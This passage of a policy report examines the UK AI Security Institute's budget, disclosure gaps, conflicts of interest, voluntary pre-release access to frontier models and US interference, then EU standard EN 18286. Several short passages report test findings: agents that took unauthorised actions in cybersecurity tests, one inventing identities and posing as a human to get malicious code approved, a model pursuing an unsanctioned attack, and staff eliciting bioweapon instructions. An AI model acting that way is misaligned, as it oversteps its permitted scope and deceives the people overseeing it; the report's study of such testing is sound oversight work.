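The £66 million is also only a plan. DSIT warns in its research plans that the yearly figures are a guide and may differ from what it finally spends, and that it may move money between years or away from programmes that disappoint. Spending is easier to check for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, because it is a separate legal body with its own act of Parliament. DSIT allocated ARIA £184 million for 2025/26 and reported spending of £152 million, apparently £32 million less than planned. The same tables don't provide the figures to make this comparison for AISI.

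The £66 million is a single figure for the whole institute, and DSIT's performance report does not break it down by type of spending. The Indian Express reports that staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year. A hundred technical staff at the top rate would cost £14.5 million in salaries, so most of the £66 million presumably goes on other staff, pensions, computing, grants and contracts. The £66 million may not cover all the public resources that AISI uses. Its website lists priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

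DSIT's report includes some achievements of AISI, chosen by the department. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, grown to over 100 technical staff and published a report on trends in AI. DSIT placed AISI's work under a goal called "technology you can trust", but its only key indicator for that goal is the share of adults who recently came across potentially harmful material online, which does not measure the quality of AISI's tests. DSIT listed ten main risks at the end of the year, but did not include the risk that a company might stop giving AISI access to its models.

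AISI's move out of DSIT will probably make its spending harder to compare over time, because the figures will be in another department's accounts from 2026/27 onwards.

### Advisers, interests and agreements

AISI is fairly open about where its leaders used to work. It names its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, on its website, and says that between them they have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It is less open about its advisory board, describing the members as leaders in national security and machine learning but naming only one, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

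The best-known conflict of interest at AISI involved its chair, Ian Hogarth, who was an early investor in Anthropic. He told The Indian Express that he sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict. Selling cost him a large gain, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion. Hogarth evidently took the problem seriously. But other staff have also come from companies that AISI tests, and some may have arrived with shares or options. The public can't learn what rules apply to them from a newspaper interview with the chair. A register would list each interest and what its owner did about it.

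DSIT's report confirms that AISI has agreements with the major developers, but it doesn't give their terms. The founding paper doesn't specify who can delay a report, and neither does AISI's website. The Indian Express reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, and Mint reports that AISI's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. An employee who thought a minister had improperly delayed a report would therefore find it hard to say so in public.

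### The other institutes

Both newspapers put CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year, and The Indian Express gives that figure for 2026. At the exchange rate it uses, AISI's planned £60 million is worth about $80 million, or eight times as much. Neither article cites a budget document, and it is unclear whether the $10 million includes staff and computing that other parts of NIST pay for. CAISI is a unit of an agency inside a department, so its spending is even harder to identify in the published totals than AISI's.

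The table compares the two institutes. "Unclear" is a weaker claim than "absent", because an institute may publish an item outside its main announcements and budget papers.

| Item | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and amounts of money | Partial: planned yearly budgets are public, but DSIT's spending tables have no row for AISI | Partial: about $10 million for 2026, from press reports |
| Contracts and grants | Partial: AISI names the winners of its largest grant programme; its contracts are unclear | Unclear |
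| Boards and advisers | Partial: AISI names its leaders but only one member of its advisory board | Partial: the acting director is public; any advisers are unclear |
| Register of interests | Unclear, though the chair's sale of his Anthropic shares is public | Unclear |
| Text of company agreements | Absent from DSIT's report, which confirms only that the agreements exist | Unclear; the Commerce Department removed a web page about them in May 2026 |
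| Rules on delaying publication | Absent from the founding paper and the website | Unclear; the administration stopped publication of model assessments in June 2026 |

Less is clear about the Canadian, Singaporean and Chinese bodies, and their structures would make their budgets harder to interpret. Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in 2024. Some of the research goes through the charity CIFAR, so tracing all the money would require the charity's accounts as well as the government's.

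Singapore's Digital Trust Centre started with S$50 million of public money before it became the safety institute, so the sum doesn't show how much Singapore spends on testing AI models. A budget for the Chinese association would show even less about spending on testing, because its members do the testing and receive their money separately. It is unclear whether any of the three bodies publishes registers of interests, agreements with companies or rules on delaying publication.

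### Company money in the Alignment Project

AISI also awards grants. In May 2024 it began a programme of up to £8.5 million, described in Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, and in 2025 it opened a £5 million fund for security research. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. Some of the companies whose models AISI tests contribute to the project.

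The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian institute, British public research funders, several philanthropic funds, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic and AWS provided computing resources. By the time AISI announced the first grants in early 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million.

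The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives an amount for only one contribution, £5.6 million from OpenAI. That is about a fifth of the £27 million fund and nearly half of the £12 million in new money. Microsoft's contribution is not stated and could be anything from almost nothing to several million pounds. AISI also did not say how much of the £27 million was British public money, or whether the total includes an estimated value for the donated computing. The Alignment Project's website lists the backers, but without amounts.

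AISI disclosed more about how it chose the projects. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" then judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The announcement doesn't name the reviewers or the board members.

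A separate group of seven expert advisers guides the project's direction. The project's website lists one of them, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch. OpenAI was not yet a backer then, but after it put in £5.6 million, the project had an adviser with a duty to one of its largest known donors. Another adviser, Bengio, also sits on AISI's advisory board. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the first 60 grants.

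Neither case is evidence of favouritism. According to the website, the advisers have a say over the direction of the research, which is different from choosing who receives funding. LawZero's project, an AI system designed to be safe and to show its reasoning, is the kind of work the fund exists to support, and excluding every organisation connected to a leading researcher would leave few good applicants. The usual remedy is a recusal rule, under which advisers leave the room when their own organisation is discussed. The fund may well have such a rule, but neither the announcement nor the website mentions one.

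OpenAI, one of the fund's donors, has published the clearest promise about donor influence. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps to administer the grant. AISI's announcement does not promise that donors have no say in the selection. Such a promise would be more reassuring from AISI, because AISI runs the selection and could be held to the promise.

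OpenAI also argues for shared funding. It says companies are best placed to do research that requires their newest models and huge amounts of computing, but have no particular advantage in more theoretical work. Independent teams can pursue ideas that don't fit a company's plans and would still be useful if today's methods failed. OpenAI adds that its money pays for additional projects that reviewers have already approved. This is plausible, since 41 shortlisted proposals went without a grant. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, so £5.6 million would pay for at least five projects at the upper end, or many more smaller ones.

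The case against these donations is that they could influence AISI and the academics who depend on the fund, even if no donor gives an order. AISI may come to need the donors. It has to judge OpenAI's models while hoping that OpenAI will contribute to the next round of grants, and a harsh report could make that less likely. The academics may avoid questions that would embarrass the fund's backers.

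The risk to AISI looks modest so far. OpenAI's contribution equals about 9% of one year's planned budget, but it goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay AISI's salaries. If OpenAI withdrew, the fund would shrink, but AISI could continue testing. AISI would depend more on companies if ministers began to treat company money as a substitute for public money, which is a good reason to publish each contribution separately.

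A newer British body may depend on companies much more. The Treasury's October 2026 package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, a contribution the Treasury called "a vote of confidence". At face value, the credits could be worth twice the government's funding, though they probably cost the companies less. If the lab built its work around those models, switching to others would also be expensive.

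Industry also supports more public money for AISI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, welcomed the extra £120 million and noted that techUK had asked the Treasury for more AISI funding. Companies may want a competent tester because its work makes their products safer and easier to sell. They may also find AISI easy to support because it has no power to stop a release. Public funding still leaves AISI more independent than company donations would, because companies can lobby for the money but can't withdraw it.

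### When secrecy is justified

Some of what AISI knows should stay private. Its staff have gotten chatbots to produce instructions for making biological weapons, and a full account of the method would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. The reporter who watched them do this for anthrax agreed not to name the AI system. Companies also have a fair claim to protect trade secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model, and would probably stop sharing them with an institute that published them.

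These reasons cover particular findings and technical details, but they hardly apply to how much Microsoft gave to a research fund or whether an evaluator owns shares in Anthropic. The institute may have security reasons to withhold an intelligence officer's name from a list of advisers, but it could still disclose how many such advisers it has and which agencies they come from. A breakdown of spending by type of weapon might reveal where Britain's defences are weak, but a breakdown into salaries, computing and grants would be of very little use to an attacker. Britain's intelligence agencies, which have more to keep secret than AISI does, publish a joint budget.

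Agreements with companies are harder to disclose because one document may contain both technical secrets and ordinary terms. The institute could black out the description of an unreleased model and still publish the clause that sets how many days the company may delay a report.

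## Can an institute stay independent of the companies it tests?

AISI depends on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for access to unreleased models, and it recruits staff from those companies. People who have worked on AI for the British government also sometimes leave to join them. A company could therefore influence an institute by withholding a model, or through officials who own its shares or hope to work for it.

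### How a voluntary access agreement works

Under an access agreement, a company lets the institute's testers use a new model for a period before launch. The testers try to make it do dangerous things and report what they find to the company, which can then fix the weaknesses before release. CAISI works in much the same way, through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA.

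A company may give the institute a version of its model that it never sells. In August 2026 AISI was testing versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the general public could not use, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this testing as "independent" and adds that the findings strengthen safeguards "in partnership with AI companies". An institute can measure a model independently and still provide the company with a useful service.

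Because the terms are confidential, it is harder to establish what AISI may publish, but it has become bolder over time. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models that were already publicly available, as Computer Weekly reported. By April 2026 it was reporting that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

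In August it reported that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. One agent had invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. These findings must have been unwelcome to the companies that developed the models. Either the companies had no power to stop publication or they chose not to use it, and the difference would matter if a company objected strongly.

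A company can leave the arrangement by no longer supplying models. An institute that left could still test any model the company sells to the public, but it would start later and without the company's help. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed at a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026 that the institute has no power over releases, and that Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for the time being.

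The companies told the same hearing how they would respond to a warning from AISI or the intelligence services. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon promised to check any such warning at once and said the company could pause training or deployment. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger, though Anthropic would presumably decide what counts as convincing. Both men warned that their companies cannot always switch off a model that runs on another firm's infrastructure.

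People have doubted this arrangement almost since AISI was founded. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI could not get access to unreleased models. The committee asked the government to list the models tested and any changes the developers had made, according to the same report. *Safety first?*, a 2024 essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for legal powers to replace the voluntary approach.

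Ministers had a good answer to this by the summer of 2026. Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, International Business Times UK reported in *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

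### From Mythos 5.1 to Gemini 4 Argon

The first warning that Washington could interrupt this access had come on 12 June, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. As written, the order also covered British testers.

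Four days later, a minister assured the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, though this did not guarantee future access (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

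On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

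De Zoete addressed the matter later that month in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. According to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". So Anthropic had treated AISI like every other foreign organisation. He added that AISI was in daily contact with its industry partners, including Anthropic, but he did not make clear whether Anthropic had made this decision freely or at the White House's request.

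On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico these were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

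A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week arguing that AISI should play a leading role in making AI safe worldwide.

The request apparently concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before the story broke.

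Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent several weeks working with the US government and the companies to "retain access" to models before their release. Asked how secure that access was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

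This was good news for AISI, but it was less conclusive than the headlines suggested. Narayan did not list the other models, and press reports on the White House request had named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. A test of a Google model therefore could not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed full cooperation.

The government was no more specific on 3 December, when Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" and had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. He named no models in his answer, which appears in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

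The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Opus 5.5 came out during the dispute. By the end of November, according to the question Elmore was answering, Anthropic had paused the release of its next frontier model. Outsiders therefore still had no clear way to tell whether AISI's access to Anthropic's models had returned to normal.

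### Dependence on companies and on Washington

Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States from access to Mythos 5.1, not only AISI. It may have been punishing AISI for its embarrassing August findings, which came out about four weeks before the model. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release in September, even though AISI had published equally unflattering findings about an OpenAI model.

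AISI did not become more cautious afterwards either. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during its tests. An institute trying to win back Anthropic's favour would probably have avoided the subject. This is fairly good evidence that AISI's dependence on companies has not softened what it publishes, though outsiders cannot check what it decides not to publish.

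The dependence on Washington looks more serious. American agencies also rely on voluntary access, and President Trump's June executive order asked officials to design another voluntary framework for it, as a congressman explained at a hearing transcribed by Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. But the US government had just shown that it could send a single letter and stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. A company would be unwise to treat that government's requests as optional, whereas AISI has no comparable threat to make.

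The harm depends on how long the American review takes and whether the company waits for both institutes before launching. If the review delays AISI's access by only a few days and the company waits, the loss is small. A delay that short would be consistent with both the American official's claim that this had always been the policy and AISI's early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the company launches in the meantime, AISI loses the chance to find a fault before the public does.

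AISI could at least study Opus 5.5 after launch, as any customer could. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations. American testing is not a full substitute, because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made this point when he called the episode a "worrying precedent".

Many critics concluded that Britain should make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when a company's safety assessment differs from a public one. It also listed the lack of legal powers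 over model access as one of ten gaps in British policy.

Such a law would help against a company that refuses access while selling its model in Britain. It would help much less in a case like Mythos 5.1, because nobody in Britain could buy that model, so a British regulator would have had little leverage over Anthropic. If the US government banned the export of a model outright, a company legally required to give Britain access to it would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

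Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, went further, saying that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". That seems too pessimistic, since AISI got at least one new American model in October. But it is hard to dispute his underlying point that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

Some also worry that legal powers would damage the relationship that makes testing possible. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should become an independent body at arm's length from ministers but not a regulator, because regulating would threaten its status as a trusted technical organisation. The Commons committee would avoid this problem by giving enforcement to a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select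 Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would then supply evidence but not impose penalties.

Some of the companies would accept more legal requirements. At the October hearing, Booth-Smith said safety rules should be mandatory, and Duff Gordon said some elements should be, starting with incident reports. Google DeepMind's representative declined to support a mandatory framework and said his company's priority was standards. A law would limit the more reluctant companies' current freedom to decide how much to cooperate.

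### The government as customer and partner

The British government also wants things from these companies that are unrelated to testing. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It signed one with OpenAI that July, covering public services, investment in data centres and sharing technical information with AISI, and a similar one with Google DeepMind in December 2025. These memoranda are statements of intent and do not oblige the government to buy anything.

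The UK government does buy from the companies AISI tests. In early 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, its main website. The biosecurity laboratory announced in October will also use model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI's research fund includes company money.

AISI's testers don't negotiate these deals and may not know their details, but ministers know them. A minister who has just announced a company's investment might be reluctant to see a harsh report on its model. There is no sign that this has happened, and AISI published its August findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic while the government had agreements with each.

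The agreements may also make access more secure, because a company that wants public contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. But access then becomes part of a larger negotiation. A company could offer to build a data centre and ask for more lenient testing in return, without either side having to put the trade in writing. Publishing the terms of access in a separate document would make such a trade harder to hide.

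### What the rules on conflicts of interest require

A conflict of interest arises when an official's private interests could influence how she does her public job, or could reasonably appear to. Governments have four main remedies. An official can declare the interest, stay out of decisions that affect it (recusal), sell the asset that causes it (divestment), or accept limits on the jobs she takes after leaving.

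Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company to join AISI but keeps her shares in the company. AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Management Code requires her to declare any shares whose value she could increase through her position. Her department decides case by case whether she must sell them or stay out of tests of that company's models.

If she joined CAISI instead, section 208 of Title 18, a US statute, would make it a crime for her to take part personally and substantially in a specific government matter that would affect her own financial interests. Those interests include the finances of her spouse and of any company with which she is negotiating a job. Holdings of up to $15,000 are exempt where specific companies are involved, but only if the shares are publicly traded. A researcher with even a modest stake in a private AI company would have to get a formal waiver,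 sell the shares or stay out of the test.

She would also be subject to an American ethics rule on former employers. For a year after leaving a company, an official should not normally work on a matter in which that company is a party, unless her agency authorises her. Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher who ran CAISI for four days, would ordinarily have needed permission to take part in testing Anthropic's models if he had left the company within the previous year.

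The rules on leaving are looser in both countries. Britain's Business Appointment Rules apply for up to two years after a civil servant leaves. Under them, the government can impose a waiting period or ban the former official from lobbying the government. An advisory committee vetted the most senior moves until October 2025, and the Civil Service Commission now handles those of senior officials. The rules are not a statute, so the government can do little to a former official who ignores them.

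US law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they personally handled. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. But an evaluator could leave CAISI and immediately start advising the safety team of a company she had tested without breaking either rule, as long as she did not try to influence her former colleagues' decisions.

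### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

The best-documented British case concerns Matt Clifford, the founding chair of ARIA, the state funder of high-risk research. ARIA is not an AI safety institute, but much of the research it funds involves AI, and Clifford was closely involved in creating AISI's forerunner. His case shows how a government department judges a conflict of interest involving an AI company.

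Clifford became chair of ARIA in July 2022 and later advised Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

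The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA had a licence to use Anthropic's technology, alongside products from other AI companies. Clifford's job at Anthropic meant that he would chair a public agency while working for one of its suppliers, and represent that supplier to the government that funded the agency. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives had handled the commercial talks behind an "ethical wall" and that Clifford had neither taken part in them nor seen them. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

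The department had known of Clifford's plans for a month. McDonald (2026), writing as science minister, told Parliament that officials learned of them on 31 July and used the government's Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies to assess whether he could remain as chair despite the actual or perceived conflict of interest. In August they agreed restrictions with the department's interim top official. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against Anthropic profiting from what he learned at ARIA.

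Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September that the arrangement created a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal and require a change of role.

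With her last question, she identified the weakness in the department's approach. Recusal works when a conflict affects a few identifiable decisions, such as whether to renew a licence. Anthropic has an interest in a large part of AI research, including work that might produce a rival to its methods. A chair who recused himself from all of it could not do much of his job, and he would still know what he had learned about other companies' plans in the meetings he did attend.

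Clifford announced on 7 September that he would step down, so that his new role would not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. McDonald dates the decision to 6 September, two days after Onwurah's letter, so the objections probably influenced it.

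Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, followed up the same day with six questions to Reynolds in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Among other things, he asked what the criteria were for judging the risks manageable, how much weight the department had given to appearances, and whether it would publish its assessment and advice.

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September with much more detail about the restrictions for the two months Clifford had left. ARIA and Anthropic would agree no partnerships in that period. Clifford would stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly, and would not use his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the restrictions.

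These terms were stricter than the August ones, at least as McDonald described them, but covered a much shorter period. The department had evidently decided that its first attempt was, or would look, too weak. An interim chair with no job at Anthropic would have avoided the overlap, but with some loss of continuity.

McDonald's letter explained the procedure and confirmed that officials had considered perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, but he did not give their criteria or assessment. He also did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. He said he was confident in the current restrictions, but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's process.

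In the United States, section 208 treats an outside employer's financial interests as the official's own, so a federal official in Clifford's position who helped decide on an Anthropic licence would risk prosecution. But recusal would satisfy that statute too, so American law might not have changed the outcome. The appointing minister would still have had to decide whether one person should hold both jobs at all.

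### Why Ian Hogarth's case was easier

AISI's first chair, Ian Hogarth, ended his conflict of interest by selling his Anthropic shares. Clifford had a continuing duty to promote Anthropic's interests, which he could end only by giving up one of his posts.

Recusal would have been almost useless for Hogarth. Anthropic was one of the few companies whose models his institute existed to test, and any finding about a competitor could also have affected the value of his shares. Selling them meant that nobody had to wonder whether he had really recused himself. This was a stronger safeguard than the one the department first accepted for Clifford, though Anthropic was less central to ARIA's work than it is to AISI's.

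Selling the stake did not remove every tie. Hogarth knew people at Anthropic, had once judged it a good investment, and could invest in AI companies again after leaving his post. It is unclear how long he held the stake after joining, or whether the government made the sale a condition of his appointment. But the remaining ties are weaker influences than a large shareholding in a company whose value was about to multiply.

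Having to sell shares can be harder on staff. Hogarth was already a successful investor, but a young researcher's shares in a former employer may be most of what she owns, and selling them early could lose her enough money to buy a house. If AISI required everyone to sell, it would probably lose some good applicants. Letting a junior tester keep her shares but not work on that company's models is a reasonable compromise, because someone else can do the work. It is harder to do this with a chair, who has no obvious substitute.

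### Where else can the state find people who know these systems?

The usual defence of hiring from AI companies is that few other people know enough. Building a frontier model requires vast computing power, so most people who have built one work for a handful of companies, and universities can't easily teach the same skills. The AI Security Institute publicises its senior recruits from the leading laboratories, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach the specialists who live there.

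There is a strong argument for hiring people from industry. An institute staffed only by people with no industry background would have fewer conflicts of interest, but companies would find it easier to mislead, because its testers might not notice when a company supplied a weak version of a model or misdescribed its training. Even the Commons committee that criticised the voluntary regime wanted the government to protect AISI's access to talent.

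This argument does less to justify Clifford's arrangement. ARIA needed a chair who could oversee a research funder, and many people can do that without also working for an AI company. The argument supports hiring someone who used to work at Anthropic, but it is not a reason for a public body's chair to work there now.

Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state when it later argues for caution. Anthropic hired Clifford only about a year after he left Downing Street, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft.

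A long ban on such moves would make recruitment harder. A researcher who takes a large pay cut to test models for two years will want to return to her field afterwards, and most of the jobs are at the companies she has been testing. If she had to wait another two years, she might never join. For most technical staff, the more urgent danger is that an evaluator discusses a job with a company while still testing its model. American law already treats a prospective employer's financial interests as the evaluator's own in that situation, and AISI could adopt the same rule without an act of Parliament.

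Size also helps an institute manage conflicts of interest. AISI is large enough to move a former Anthropic engineer to a test of a Google model and still have enough people to test Anthropic's next model. A smaller institute with only two or three people who understand the newest systems may have to either use a tester with a conflict or skip the test.

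## How do standards bodies answer for rules that gain legal force?

A European AI standard can gain legal force, unlike a report from AISI or CAISI. Once the European Commission has endorsed a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. Private organisations write these standards, and AI company employees sit on the drafting committees, so the companies influence the standards more directly than they influence an institute's tests.

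EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete the whole process. A quality management system is a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, and for recording who is responsible for what. Article 17 of the AI Act requires one from companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The article lists what the procedures must cover, and the standard describes them in more detail.

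### How EN 18286 gained legal force

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and revised its request in 2025, after the AI Act had become law. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC.

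Experts in one of JTC 21's five working groups wrote EN 18286. They work by consensus, which in standards bodies means that nobody important to the outcome keeps objecting; it doesn't require a vote. The group's convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms.

The experts first argued over whether Europe needed its own text. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous committee member who recalled a "big push" from large American technology companies to use it. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also served as JTC 21's editor for the European version.

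The two sides disagreed about the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed harm to a rejected job applicant against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. The experts went through the standard line by line, kept what fitted and wrote the rest. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

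The working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The draft then went to a public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. ETUC explained a month later that anyone from a member country could comment without joining a national body. DIN sold copies of the draft from €149.80 during its comment period, although it also lets registered users read drafts online.

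CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 and published it in July. It had no legal effect yet, because the European Commission had to assess it. The Commission often pays outside consultants to assess standards, and has used the professional services firm EY. But EY has staff in JTC 21 and clients in the industry. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that its own officials would assess the AI standards.

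The officials use the consultants' checklist. They ask, for example, whether each requirement is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether somebody else could reproduce the tests. They also ask whether the requirements concern the product and not the company that makes it. This criterion suits a standard for toys better than one for quality management, since Article 17 itself regulates the company.

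The Commission had also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, when about a dozen officials found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. That early review may well have had more effect than the final one, because the experts could still change the text easily.

On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation created the presumption of conformity. BSI, the British standards body, had advertised the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" in July, almost three months too early, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

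Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and follows EN 18286. Once the high-risk rules apply, a regulator who doubts the firm's procedures has to show why they fall short of Article 17, whereas a firm that wrote its own procedures would have to show that they comply. The presumption covers only quality management, so a firm with excellent procedures on paper could still sell a biased product. It would need other standards, or its own evidence, to show that it meets the duties on data and accuracy.

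| Stage | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | The EU budget |
| Drafting | Experts, by consensus | Mostly the experts' employers or the experts themselves; EU grants help four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment |
| Enquiry and formal vote | National standards bodies | The national bodies, from membership fees, sales of standards and other income |
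| Assessment and citation | The Commission | The EU budget |
| Use | Each company | Companies that buy the standard |

The four organisations can comment at every stage but have no vote. Their EU funding averages about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to AI.

If a cited standard is poor, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A trade union or a rejected job applicant can't start that procedure. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard and write its own rules, known as common specifications, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Refusing a standard that arrives late would leave companies with little guidance just before their duties begin, so the threat of refusal becomes less credible as drafting drags on.

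### Who writes the text

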